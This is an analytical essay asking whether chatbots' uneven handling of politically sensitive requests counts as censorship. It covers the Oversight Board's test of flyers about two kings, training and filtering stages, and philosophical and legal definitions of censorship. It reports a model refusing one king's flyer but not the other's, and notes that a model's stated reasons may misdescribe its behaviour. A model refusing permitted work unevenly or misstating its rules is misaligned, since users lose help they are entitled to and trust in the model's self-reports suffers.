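# Do uneven chatbot answers on politically sensitive topics amount to censorship?

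## How chatbots come to answer political questions differently

A chatbot is a program that replies to typed requests in ordinary language, using text generated by a large language model. Companies such as Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI build these models, and one model can underlie many products, from the company's own chatbot to a bank's customer-service tool. Chatbots often answer questions about governments, wars and elections unevenly. When two requests differ only in the country, person, viewpoint or language involved, a chatbot may answer one and refuse the other, or answer both with different content or tone. People disagree about whether to call that censorship.

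*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the expert body that reviews Meta's decisions on speech, tested models with requests built from a template. One request said there was a protest in the United Kingdom and asked for a flyer criticising King Charles III. Another used the same wording for Thailand and King Vajiralongkorn. Thailand enforces a lèse-majesté law, which makes it a crime to criticise or insult royalty, while Britain enforces no such law. One Anthropic model wrote the flyer criticising Charles every time but never wrote the one criticising Vajiralongkorn.

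People who call this censorship point out that a person in Brisbane, who is not bound by Thai law, gets less help writing a flyer that criticises the Thai king than one that criticises the British king. The Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy", meaning that a model spreads one state's speech restrictions to users outside that state's reach. Those who reject the word reply that the person can still write the flyer, that no Thai official need have asked for anything, and that a company's tool is not censoring anyone when it turns down a job. Others object to the unequal treatment of the two kings, which a chatbot could avoid by refusing both requests, though it would then be less useful to protesters. The chatbot also misleads the user if it claims never to criticise heads of state when it has just criticised one. A cautious engineer might see nothing wrong, since anyone who hands out the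 flyer in Bangkok could go to prison, and the chatbot cannot determine who will hand it out or where.

This dispute is partly about the facts of who decided on the refusal, if anyone did, and at what point between collecting a model's training text and displaying its answer.

### Where an answer takes shape

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, which they choose and filter. Those choices set the model's defaults. If most of the documents about an event call it a riot and few call it an uprising, the model is more likely to use "riot" in its answer. If the collection contains little about a president, the model may give a thin or hesitant answer even if nobody intended it, which is partly why the Oversight Board asked about offices as well as named leaders. Text written under censorship leaves things out, and those gaps carry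 over to the model. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much of this material is political and which way it leans.

A developer cannot easily rule out a particular statement at this stage. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that the collections are too large for anyone to remove every passage a government might object to. Even if someone did, a model can make things up, and some of that will be objectionable too.

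The next stage is post-training, in which developers shape how the model behaves, including what it refuses. They give it examples of instructions properly followed, then reward it, over many trial answers, for replies that fit their preferences. Much of how a model handles politics comes from this stage. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes rewarding its model, Claude, for answers that reflect a set of values and traits, including equal depth for opposing political viewpoints. One trait that Anthropic has used includes the line "my role is to inform, not to guide personal development". A model trained this way may well list arguments when the user wanted a verdict.

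Post-training can also produce behaviour that nobody specified. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the document, and that models can apply lessons from training to new situations in ways it did not intend. The Thai flyer might be such a case. If developers rewarded a model for not putting people in danger, and its training text included many accounts of prosecutions of the king's critics, it could end up refusing the flyer even though no developer had considered Thailand. It is also possible that a developer did consider Thailand and rewarded the refusal. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases by looking at the refusal or by asking the model to explain it, since the Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons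 are not a reliable account of what produced its output.

The operator, whoever runs the product, then adds standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Engineers call this text the system prompt, and an operator can rewrite it without retraining the model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) allows the model to discuss "virtually any topic factually and objectively" but restricts creative writing, where the model should avoid real, named public figures. The restriction mentions no country, so it would apply to a comic poem about either king.

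A few lines in a system prompt can also instruct a chatbot to discuss a particular news story or to avoid it. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, reproduced a passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models in June 2026. The passage instructs the model to confirm that the suspension happened, treat the controls like any other current political topic, and give a fair account rather than personal opinions.

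When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks its own rules above those of the developer who builds a product on its model, and the developer's above the user's. Objectivity is a default that a developer or user can override, but only with an explicit instruction. A firm that builds on OpenAI's model can therefore give its product a political point of view, within safety limits, without having to show its customers the instruction. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose.

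Filters are programs separate from the model. An input filter checks the request before the model starts on it, and an output filter checks the answer on its way to the user. Ablove and colleagues inspected the traffic between browser and server for five Chinese services (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen) and found blocks at both points and around the web search that some answers use. The user might get an error message, a stock sentence, or a pop-up suggesting another topic. Some answers began to appear and then vanished. An output filter can block the answer to a harmless question because of what it contains, even if it is true. When asked who leads China, the Qwen model produced an ordinary reply naming Xi Jinping, which reached the user's computer, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content.

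Ablove and colleagues also explain why a company would use filters when it can train a model to refuse. Trained refusals are inconsistent because a model picks its words partly at random, and users find phrasings that get around them. So a provider under a strict legal duty wants something more reliable.

Some filters let the model answer but give it an extra instruction first. According to the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic may insert such instructions, called reminders, into a conversation when a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) detects something.

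Filters also differ between the app that most people use and the programming interface that researchers use. The Oversight Board reached its models through cloud services and switched off the services' optional filters, so it tested the models rather than the chatbots. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked Google's Gemini their questions a second time with the default safety filters on, because app users cannot change them.

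### From error message to slant

Suppose a user asks how President Oru has governed Varenia (both are invented). Oru has built a railway, and last year he won re-election after jailing his two main rivals. A chatbot can fail to answer this question in ways that range from obvious to hard to notice.

| Kind of answer | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Error message | "Request blocked: content policy." |
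| Fixed denial | "Sorry, this subject is outside what I can discuss." |
| Composed denial | "Varenian law punishes insults to President Oru, so I would rather not assess his record." |
| Change of subject | "Varenia has a lovely coast. Shall I suggest an itinerary?" |
| Two-sided answer without a verdict | "Supporters credit him with the railway; critics point to the jailing of his rivals. It depends on what you value." |
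| Answer with warnings added | "He built a railway and jailed his two main rivals before winning re-election. Repeating this in Varenia may be a crime, and accounts of the arrests may be biased." |
| Answer with facts missing | "He built the country's railway and won re-election last year." |
| Answer with a slant | "He brought order and a railway to a divided country, though some critics abroad object to the jailing of two rivals." |

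The error message and the two denials are refusals, because the chatbot visibly doesn't do what the user asked. Noels and colleagues divide refusals in the same way and treat their form as a clue to the stage that produced them. An error, or identical wording in reply to plainly different requests, suggests a filter, while wording that varies between replies suggests post-training. This clue can be misleading, because an operator could write a stock sentence into the system prompt, and the model would then repeat it word for word without a filter.

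Noels and colleagues call refusals "hard censorship" and silent omission or downplaying "soft censorship". These labels describe a chatbot's output without explaining what caused it. The researchers first define censorship as deliberate restriction, but drop "deliberate" in a footnote because outsiders often cannot establish intent. In their results, "censorship" therefore includes restriction that may not have been deliberate.

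Replies in the middle of the scale are hard to classify. Noels and colleagues count a wholly off-topic reply as hard censorship, along with open refusals. Research on politicians' answers uses different categories. *PolERo* (2026), a study of political evasion in Romanian, separates a "clear non-reply", where the speaker openly declines, from "ambivalent" replies, which include dodging, deflection and half-answers. Oru's coastal itinerary would therefore be grouped with refusals under the first scheme but count as an evasion under the second.

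Two-sided answers raise a similar problem. The Oversight Board counted them as refusals when its prompt demanded a yes or a no, and did the same with a flyer that was merely neutral about its target. Both choices were reasonable given what the prompts asked for. But a student who wanted an overview of Oru's record would consider the two-sided answer in the table a good one, so a refusal rate means little unless readers know what the prompts requested and how refusals were counted.

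Added warnings remove nothing from the content, but they may discourage a reader from using it. The last two rows differ because the user cannot detect the fault from the answer alone. The railway-and-re-election line is entirely true. It is an omission only if a reader could reasonably expect to hear about the jailed rivals, and anyone who calls it one has to defend that expectation. The slanted line mentions the rivals but uses emphasis framing, which steers a reader's judgement by stressing some true considerations without denying the others.

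### Four things an answer can vary with

The requests about the two kings differ in subject country, the country a request is about. To isolate this factor, the Oversight Board changed the country and the leader or institution named in its prompts, but wrote them all in English, sent them all from Australia and used the same generic system prompt.

User country is the country the person asking is in. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI would keep offering its global ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates, but planned to adjust it where Emirati law prohibits content and to inform users when that happens. The same English sentence could then get different replies in Abu Dhabi and Lisbon. User country also affects how a refusal should be described. A refusal to criticise the Thai king might be called "censorship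 by proxy" when the user is in Brisbane, but in Bangkok it may be compliance with local law, which people may condemn on other grounds.

A chatbot's answer can vary with the query language, which is the language of the request. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a university study, separate from the Board's, in which researchers asked ChatGPT in English and then in Chinese whether China is a democracy. Because a model learns each language largely from what people have published in it, differences in the training text can lead to different answers even without any rule about China.

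Albergotti's report also covers a national edition, a version of a chatbot built for one country. OpenAI was developing this edition of ChatGPT for the Emirati government's use, through extra post-training with the Abu Dhabi company G42. A person who worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published the same day as the report, set limits on such adaptation. Localisation may alter language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and each response must disclose anything left out for legal reasons. OpenAI makes those promises for services it provides directly to consumers, so it is unclear how far they would bind an edition made for a government.

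News coverage tends to conflate these differences. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, an article for Fortune, presented the language comparison and the Board's subject-country test as joint evidence that the effects of China's information controls reach American models, and contrasted both with a high score that Anthropic reports for Claude's even-handedness. That score concerns viewpoint, specifically whether a model argues one political side as fully as the other. A model could score perfectly and still agree to write a flyer against one king but not another. Comparing answers in English and Chinese also cannot establish how a model treats an English speaker's criticism of the Saudi crown prince. The Board's results cannot show what answer a student in Bangkok would get if she asked in Thai about the Thai king, because she differs from the Board's Australian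 tester in both location and language.

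## What makes an act censorship

Two people can agree about everything that happened when a model refused to write the flyer about the Thai king, including who decided on the refusal, and still disagree about whether it was censorship. They may mean different things by the word. The main definitions come from people who were thinking about book inspectors, newspaper editors, social media companies and academic journals, and it is easier to see how they work in those cases than with chatbots.

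### Silencing by the state

The narrowest definition limits censorship to governments. The World Economic Forum's *How can we understand censorship in the 21st Century?* (2018) quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, which describes a censor as an official who inspects books, journals and plays before publication to make sure they contain nothing "immoral, heretical, or offensive to the government". Sandefur's *Censorship* (2008), an entry in a libertarian encyclopedia, defines censorship as the coercive silencing of dissent by political authorities, generally to protect an official orthodoxy or stop unauthorised ideas from spreading.

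Messina (2023) thinks private parties can censor, but in *Private Censorship* he also gives several good reasons to treat governments separately. During the First World War, the United States imprisoned Charles Schenck, a socialist party official, over a pamphlet that urged conscripts to evade the draft. When a newspaper or television network wrongly suppresses something, nobody goes to jail, and the story can come out elsewhere. It is also easier to leave a platform than a country.

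But the state account excludes acts that almost everyone calls censorship. In 1933 German students organised public burnings of books they considered anti-German, and Messina argues that they would have been censoring even if the Nazi state had had no programme of its own. More recently the American network CBS cut a musical short about Chinese censorship from its drama *The Good Fight* and put up a notice telling viewers that CBS had censored the content. Cohen and Cohen argue in *The Possibility and Defensibility of Nonstate 'Censorship'* that if only governments could censor, the word "government" in "government censorship" would be redundant, and we would need another term for what everyone else does when they limit speech.

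It can also be hard for readers to tell whether the state is behind a private newspaper's editorial decisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reported that Venezuela's government had used shell companies and phantom buyers to gain influence over independent media. After anonymous buyers took control of *Ultimas Noticias*, the country's largest-circulation newspaper, its investigations editor resigned because a new editor demanded what she considered politically motivated changes to a story.

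In *Tools for Thinking About Censorship*, on the blog Ex Urbe, the historian Ada Palmer argues against drawing any line between state and private censorship. She writes that most censorship is self-censorship, and that an outside power intentionally cultivates most self-censorship. In UChicago News' *What is the difference between ‘censorship’ and ‘information control’*, she gives the example of Descartes, who held back his ideas out of fear after the Church condemned Galileo. Some scholars whose definitions start with the state have broadened them to cover such cases. The historian Antoon De Baets, whose work Zeeman (2026) reviews in *Modalities of censorship in history production*, includes control that others impose with a government's connivance, and control by "other powers".

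### Anyone who blocks another person's speech

For the philosophers Cohen and Cohen, one agent censors another by intentionally suppressing, denying or withholding some liberty to communicate. The censor need not be a state. A neighbour whose lawnmower drowns out your conversation doesn't censor you, because she didn't mean to. If Joe tries to knock Jim off a platform but Jim keeps hold of the microphone and carries on speaking, Joe has only attempted to censor him.

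This definition makes censorship very common. You censor a telemarketer by hanging up, parents censor their children by making them be quiet at bedtime, and a journal editor censors an author by rejecting a manuscript without sending it to reviewers. Cohen and Cohen accept these results and argue that people overlook such cases because there is nothing wrong with them. In their view, shushing someone in a theatre differs from locking that person in a cell in degree, which depends on how many people an act constrains, how effectively, in how many settings and for how long.

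Messina objects that if any restraint on speech counts, it is hard to see why anyone would care about censorship. He begins with a definition close to theirs, on which A censors B by intentionally preventing B from expressing or accessing an idea, or by imposing a burden to discourage it. But a professor who takes marks off students for speaking without raising their hands would meet this definition, and it would be strange to call her a censor. So Messina compares clear cases, including North Korea's control of the press, Schenck's imprisonment, the book burnings and CBS's cut, and finds that the censor objected to the content in each. He concludes that censorship is the attempted suppression of content because the censor considers it dangerous, a threat to some moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or bad for the censor's own material interests.

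The rule about raising hands isn't censorship on this definition, since the professor doesn't care what the students say. A biology professor who cuts short a student's speech about the military-industrial complex isn't censoring either, if she would do the same to any other digression. But she would be censoring if she kept relevant controversial views out of a discussion. Unlike Cohen and Cohen, Messina counts failed attempts as censorship. He points out that far more people have read Schenck's argument because the government imprisoned him.

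Material interests are the weakest part of the definition. The Washington Examiner's review of the book, *Does it take a government to censor?*, compares an editor at a gardening magazine with one at a political magazine who drops a commissioned piece on identity politics because subscribers would cancel. The reviewer thinks only the political case is the sort of censorship people worry about, but Messina's definition covers both because both editors are protecting their income. Messina could drop material interests from the list, but then his definition would no longer cover CBS's cut, which he says the network made for business reasons.

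### Selection as censorship

Other scholars count anything that shapes what people can say as censorship. Drawing on Michel Foucault, Pierre Bourdieu and Judith Butler, they argue that language, professional training, markets and social convention make some statements possible by making others impossible, well before any official intervenes. Matthew Bunn reviewed this work in 2015 under the name "New Censorship Theory". He describes the view it opposes as treating censorship as "external, coercive, and repressive". If communication always depends on selection, and selection always suppresses something, then censorship is a normal part of communication and doesn't need a particular person to carry it out. *Silencing oneself, silencing others* (Candea 2019) cites research on a region of Madagascar where people use small everyday evasions to avoid speaking about the history of slavery. The researcher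 calls this censorship without real censors.

In his introduction to Getty's *Censorship and Silencing*, Robert Post explains an argument from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's essay in that volume, "The Ontology of Censorship". If "censorship" refers to everything that limits what people can express, the concept doesn't distinguish one thing from another. People still use the word to complain about particular decisions, so Schauer infers that they are really judging who should have "content-determining authority". In an example that Candea quotes, Americans generally accept that librarians choose which books to stock but would object if the government told librarians which ones to remove, even though the same book could be missing either way. Schauer thinks someone will always have to make such choices, and that calling a choice censorship is a way of saying the wrong people made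 it.

Post objects that the broader theory ignores important differences by treating James Joyce's struggle to publish *Ulysses* as the same kind of thing as a poor client's struggle to be heard by her own lawyer. The philosopher Rae Langton, who contributed to the same volume, also rejects the idea that censorship is everywhere, because a word used to criticise something has to refer to something people could put right.

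Zeeman replies that censorship can be everywhere without being the same everywhere, so scholars can still study how it operates in different places. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular refusal was censorship, because the answer will always be yes. The theory also has trouble explaining why a state would leave alone speech it has the power to silence. Candea notes, for example, that Italian courts have applied a ban on fascist propaganda surprisingly sparingly.

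### Blocking science for reasons other than quality

In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) define scientific censorship as an effort to keep particular scientific ideas from an audience for any reason except that the science is poor. Experts routinely reject one another's work, and under this definition a journal that turns down a paper for failing to meet conventional standards has not censored it. The censor need not be a government or have bad motives. Clark and colleagues argue that scientists do much of the censoring themselves, often to protect vulnerable groups or to save a colleague's career.

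Clark and colleagues also distinguish censorship, which targets ideas, from discrimination, which targets people. Cohen and Cohen describe a teacher who tells the female students to be quiet during a class on abortion because, he says, they have nothing of value to contribute. Cohen and Cohen consider this censorship, but under Clark and colleagues' distinction it is discrimination, because he objects to the speakers and has not heard what they would say.

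Clark and colleagues define "hard" and "soft" censorship differently from Noels and colleagues, who apply the terms to chatbots. For Clark and colleagues, hard censorship means that an authority such as a government, university or journal uses its power to prevent an idea from spreading. Soft censorship means social punishment, or the threat of it, such as ostracism or damage to someone's reputation. Under these definitions, a chatbot that silently leaves out a fact is engaging in neither kind, or at most the hard kind, whereas Noels and colleagues would call the omission soft censorship.

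Exempting rejections for poor quality is difficult because people disagree about quality and can use it as a pretext. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a study by Ceci and colleagues in which ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but did not apply them consistently. Reviewers may not notice that they are stricter with conclusions they dislike. Authors also mistake deserved rejections for censorship. It is usually impossible to tell from one decision whether a rejection was censorship, because that would take a second paper with the same methods and a different conclusion.

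Not every restriction on research is censorship. In *Reply to Darlow and Gray* (2024), Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues distinguish concern about how researchers treat participants from concern about what happens once findings circulate. They count only efforts to stop findings from circulating as censorship.

### Five cases

Suppose a biologist in Varenia, the invented country led by President Oru, finds that a state-owned mine has poisoned a river. She writes a book about it, and the interior ministry seizes and pulps the copies. This is censorship on all the accounts. There is an agent (the ministry) and a suppressed party (the biologist). The ministry obstructs her because it objects to what she wrote, and it controls the channel, since it can seize the book wherever it is on sale. The accounts differ when one of these conditions is missing or doubtful.

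Now suppose that the ministry leaves her alone but a newspaper editor rejects her article. Cohen and Cohen call this censorship whatever his reason. Messina calls it censorship if the editor was afraid of offending the mine's owners, but not if he had a better article for the space. For Clark and colleagues, it is not censorship if he thought the science was weak. Requiring an objection to the content keeps ordinary editing out of the definition, but it makes censorship easy to deny, because an editor can nearly always give another reason. Messina also has to account for Robert Darnton's finding that many state censors were authors themselves and spent much of their time improving books. Messina answers that these officials did two jobs, and censored only when they suppressed books that offended religion, morality or the state.

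A library that does not buy the book raises the same problem about reasons. Lester Asheim's 1953 article, *Not Censorship But Selection*, proposed a test that librarians still use. Pinnell-Stevens quotes him in *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace* as saying that the selector's approach is positive, the censor's is negative, and the selector aims to multiply the points of view on offer. The test works when a librarian announces that a book is unfit for the public, but less well when she spends a small budget on something else, because she can truthfully describe every rejection as a positive choice of another book. A public library also belongs to the state, and Post observes that someone could call its reasons ideological whatever it buys.

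The library case also raises the question of how much control a censor needs. The librarian controls one set of shelves, and readers can buy the book elsewhere. But if censorship required complete control, governments would seldom censor. Cohen and Cohen cite the Comstock Act of 1873, which made it a crime to send "lascivious" material through the American mail but did not stop people from handing it to one another. They conclude that censorship can be partial. A drawback of this view is that it implies a person with one bookshelf can censor, though only slightly.

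Next, the biologist asks a ghostwriter to write the book for her, and he declines. He may be busy, or he may support the mine. Either way, she is as free to write and publish as she was before, so it is hard to say what he has obstructed. For Messina and for Clark and colleagues, disliking the content would not make him a censor unless he was also trying to keep the book from appearing. Cohen and Cohen's definition is less clear. An editor who rejects a manuscript withholds access to a journal, and a broad reading of "withholds" might also cover a ghostwriter who withholds his labour. The narrower reading seems better, since a liberty to express yourself does not normally include a claim on someone else's work. The objection to it is that if she cannot write well and he is the only ghostwriter in Varenia, his refusal could end the project as surely as a ban.

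Finally, a shop stops selling a magazine that carries the biologist's article, after a minister telephones the owner. Someone who didn't know about the call would see only a private business choosing its stock, and would miss the political authority's part in the decision. On the state account, it matters whether the minister threatened the owner or merely complained, though a minister may not need to say anything that sounds like a threat. Messina's definition could apply to both the minister, for protecting the government's reputation, and the owner, for protecting his business. If censorship requires an agent, the search for one therefore cannot stop at the person who carried out the act. It is also an open question whether censorship requires intent, as most of these definitions assume.

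If the biologist hears what happened and decides not to publish her next article, no one has blocked it. She seems to be both censor and censored, which is awkward for any definition that requires a suppressed party distinct from the agent. Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, connects the growing prominence of the idea of self-censorship with a shift of attention from the state to social threats to speech. Palmer's account avoids the problem in this case, because the minister made the biologist afraid and so counts as the outside power. The suppressed party may also be an audience. Messina's definition covers stopping people from accessing content as well as from expressing it, and Howard, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Freedom of Speech*, bases the right to free speech on people's interests in listening as well as speaking. Varenians who live by the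 river have lost the chance to read the biologist's article, even if she no longer minds. It is less obvious whose speech, if anyone's, a chatbot's refusal suppresses.

The table applies the accounts to the five cases. "All selection" stands for New Censorship Theory in its broadest form, without Schauer's question about who should decide.

| Case | State only | Cohen and Cohen | Messina | All selection | Clark and colleagues |
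|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry pulps the book | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editor rejects the article | No | Yes | If he fears or opposes the content | Yes | If he wants to block it, and not for poor science |
| Library does not buy the book | No, unless officials forbid it | If the librarian deliberately turned it down | If she fears or opposes the content | Yes | If she wants to block it, and not for poor science |
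| Ghostwriter declines | No | Doubtful | Only if he is trying to stop the book | Yes | Only if he is trying to stop it, and not for poor science |
| Shop drops the magazine after the call | If the minister coerced the owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least by the minister |

### Whether censorship is always wrong

An act can be censorship without being wrong. Messina shows this by changing the CBS case. Suppose the executives had cut a scene that gave accurate, step-by-step instructions for building a bomb from household goods, and then showed a character setting it off at a political rally much like a real one due to take place soon. Cutting the scene because they thought it dangerous would be censorship, but it would also be the right thing to do if they were right about the danger.

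Cohen and Cohen think that private owners may exclude speech from their property for almost any reason, except in an emergency. Their main reply to critics is that speakers have other ways to be heard. Someone banned by a social media company can still speak on a pavement, rent a billboard or write to a newspaper. They admit that these alternatives may cost more and work less well, but they don't think this gives anyone a right to the company's platform. The public can boycott or shame an owner who excludes people arbitrarily.

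Messina agrees that the law should treat private censors differently from the state, but he denies that people act well whenever they act within their rights. A restaurant owner has the right to hire her unreliable cousin over nine better candidates, but she treats those candidates badly if she does. He therefore also asks, among other things, whether a private censor has a legitimate aim, pursues it openly, has something close to a monopoly and imposes proportionate penalties. He imagines a social network that openly restricts itself to conservative opinion, and thinks it should be free to do so. He then imagines another that presents itself as open to everyone but secretly tells its moderators to remove anyone whose views fall outside the Republican Party's platform. Both networks censor, but the second also deceives its members, who could complain about the deception without mentioning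 free speech.

When private censorship is wrong for reasons other than fraud or some other violation of rights, Messina thinks it is wrong because it harms public discussion. He takes this from John Stuart Mill, who argued that silencing a correct opinion deprives people of the truth, and silencing a mistaken one deprives them of a clearer understanding of it. Mill's argument is strongest when the censor affects many people who have few other sources. One editor's rejection may do almost no harm of this kind, but the same decision by every editor in a country could do a great deal.

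### A neutral word or a condemning one

Cohen and Cohen, like Messina, use "censorship" as a descriptive term and argue separately about whether a particular act is justified. Dwyer, in *Censorship*, gives the best reason for this. If censorship is bad by definition, calling a ban censorship asserts that the ban is bad, which the person imposing it denies, without giving a reason to oppose it. A neutral definition also lets people study censorship before they agree about its ethics. Clark and colleagues, for instance, allow that the benefits of scientific censorship may sometimes outweigh its harms, and say that nobody yet has the data to determine whether they do.

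Most people, however, use the word as an accusation. Candea argues that calling something censorship marks it as illegitimate silencing, and that scholars cannot remove this meaning by redefining the term. He describes members of the French film classification board who firmly reject the label "censors" and call themselves "classifiers". They would have little reason to object if the word were neutral. Using the word to condemn also reserves it for cases that deserve attention, such as a ministry pulping a book, and excludes a parent's choices at bedtime. On Schauer's view, people already use the word this way, applying it after they have decided that someone should not have been the one to choose.

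The condemning use makes censorship harder to establish, because someone who counted a thousand refusals would still have to show that the company had no legitimate authority to make them. Candea suggests that people judge this authority partly by whether those who silence others accept comparable limits on themselves, which may be why academics tolerate peer review more readily than writers tolerated communist censors. This is a plausible account of how people judge authority, but it doesn't establish when their judgements are right. Messina mentions a position between the two uses, on which the fact that an act is censorship always counts against it, but stronger considerations can outweigh that fact.

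The neutral sense of "censorship" is better for measuring what chatbots do, because researchers can apply it without first settling who ought to control a model's answers. But many readers will still take the word as an accusation. Researchers who count refusals as censorship in the neutral sense should say so, and they cannot then use the word's bad reputation as evidence that the refusals were wrong.

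### A checklist

A refusal, omission or slanted answer that clearly meets all five conditions is censorship under Messina's definition and, if it succeeds, under Cohen and Cohen's. The state account also requires that a government use coercion. Clark and colleagues' definition also requires that the restricted idea be scientific and that the reason for restricting it be something other than poor quality. Someone who uses the word to condemn also has to show that the restriction was illegitimate.

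1. Agent: which person or organisation imposed the restriction, and did anyone put pressure on them? Only the view that all selection is censorship does without an agent.
2. Suppressed party: who lost the chance to say something, or to hear it? If people silenced themselves, who gave them reason to?
3. Obstruction: did the act block communication, or try to, or did someone merely decline to help? Persuading a person not to speak does not count.
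4. Objection to the content: would the decision have been different if the content had expressed another view and everything else had stayed the same? If it changes only with the identity of the speaker, discrimination may be the better word.
5. Control over the channel: what other ways of speaking or finding out were available, and how much more would they have cost?

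## Whose speech a chatbot's refusal could suppress

When a chatbot refuses to write a flyer criticising King Vajiralongkorn, no existing flyer is suppressed, so anyone who calls the refusal censorship has to say who lost the chance to speak or to hear something. It could be the user, or writers whose criticisms of the king never reach her. But the words might instead belong to the company that built the model, or even to the model, in which case the refusal could simply be a speaker deciding not to speak.

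### The user who wants a flyer

A chatbot's refusal could suppress the speech of a user who wanted help saying something. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) compares a chatbot to a video camera. American courts have held that the First Amendment, which stops governments from restricting speech, protects people who film the police in public. Filming lets people say something later, though it is not itself speech. The paper argues that the same protection should cover AI programs, which people use to research, draft and edit what they publish. If an American state banned chatbots from writing flyers against its governor, it would be restricting its residents' speech, even though they could still write the flyers themselves.

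Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, also gives everyone the right to seek, receive and share information and ideas of every kind across national borders (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Freedom of information, opinion and expression*, 2013). The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), an official interpretation of the article, lists posters, banners and pamphlets among the forms of expression it covers, and heads of state among the people who may legitimately be criticised. A person in Brisbane therefore has a right to make a flyer about the king of Thailand.

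But the right to make a flyer doesn't oblige anyone else to make it for you. Similarly, the court decisions about filming stop the police from interfering with a camera, but they don't require anyone to lend one. The person in Brisbane can still write the flyer without the chatbot, just as the Varenian biologist could still write after the ghostwriter turned her down.

A user's claim to be helped needs some other basis. The company may have promised help, for instance by selling a subscription to a general-purpose writing tool. A customer who is refused then has a complaint about the service, which the company could avoid in future by advertising the restriction. Or the user might say that the company has tampered with her tool. A manufacturer might similarly sell an otherwise normal camera whose shutter locks when someone points it at the Thai king. Customers could buy another brand, but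 many people would still say that the manufacturer was obstructing photographers, because the photographer takes the picture and the manufacturer has added an obstacle.

Whether a refusal is more like the locked shutter or the ghostwriter depends on how much of the work the user has done. It resembles the locked shutter if she has written her criticisms and only wants the chatbot to correct the spelling. The Oversight Board's prompt named a target and left the model to think of the criticisms, which is a ghostwriter's job.

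The Board bases its case on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which every company has a responsibility to respect human rights and to address harms to them in which it is involved. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, likewise argues that companies offering general-purpose generative AI should respect freedom of expression. But this responsibility does not establish that declining to write a flyer harms the user's freedom of expression, since it might only fail to assist it.

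### The user who wants information

Now suppose the user asks why people in Thailand have protested against the monarchy. She wants to read something, and her best-known legal support is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A 1962 law required the Post Office to hold unsealed foreign mail that officials classed as "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card and destroyed the item unless the card was returned within 20 days. When Corliss Lamont, who published pamphlets, got a card for a copy of the *Peking Review*, he sued instead of returning the card. The Court ruled for him, reasoning that people would hesitate to ask officials for reading matter the government had condemned, especially those who might fear for their jobs, such as teachers without tenure.

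The sender of the *Peking Review* was abroad, and it was unclear whether foreign governments had any First Amendment rights. Justice Brennan wrote in a separate opinion that the Court did not need to decide this, because the addressees were claiming their own right. Without that right, he wrote, there would be "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers". According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners’ Rights in the Time of Propaganda*, this was the first case to hold definitively that the First Amendment protects listeners independently of speakers.

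Volokh and colleagues consider listeners' rights the strongest argument for protecting AI output. Readers have an interest in Aristotle's works even though he is dead and has no rights, so they can also have an interest in text from a program with "no self to express". *Lamont* therefore suggests that a refusal could have a victim even if nobody was speaking. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) objects that a right to hear speech covers only speech, which it argues requires intention. The sound of a falling tree doesn't become speech because someone hears it. This objection could matter a great deal in court, but it matters less to a reader who hasn't learned why people protested, whether or not the missing text counts as speech.

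In *Lamont*, the Court found that the law violated Lamont's rights even though he could have received his magazine by mailing a card. By the same reasoning, a chatbot may obstruct a user even if it would answer the same question worded differently.

The case differs from most refusals because the magazine already existed, a sender had mailed it, and a government agency obstructed its delivery. The closest chatbot equivalent is an output filter, as when the service hid the Qwen model's completed answer about who leads China. If a developer trains a model to refuse, there is no finished answer to withhold, so the obstruction is harder to demonstrate. But it would be odd if a company could escape the charge of censorship by moving a restriction from a filter into training, since its users would learn no more than before.

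The right to seek information under Article 19 does not oblige a private company to answer anyone. The UN Human Rights Committee reads the right as including access to information held by public bodies, and by other bodies when they carry out public functions, which might cover a chatbot run by a ministry to answer citizens' questions. The Committee also expects states to protect people from private parties who would impair their freedom of expression, to the extent that the right can apply between private parties. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise says that states may need to take positive measures even in relations between individuals, and warns that badly designed filters could, at worst, become censorship.

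Bassini (2025), in *Speech without a Speaker*, reports that American courts have declined to treat social media platforms as arms of the state, while national courts in Europe have ruled inconsistently on whether users can invoke free expression against the platforms. Even on the broader European view, the duty to protect free expression falls first on the state. A user whose question goes unanswered may therefore have a better legal complaint against her government, for failing to regulate, than against the company.

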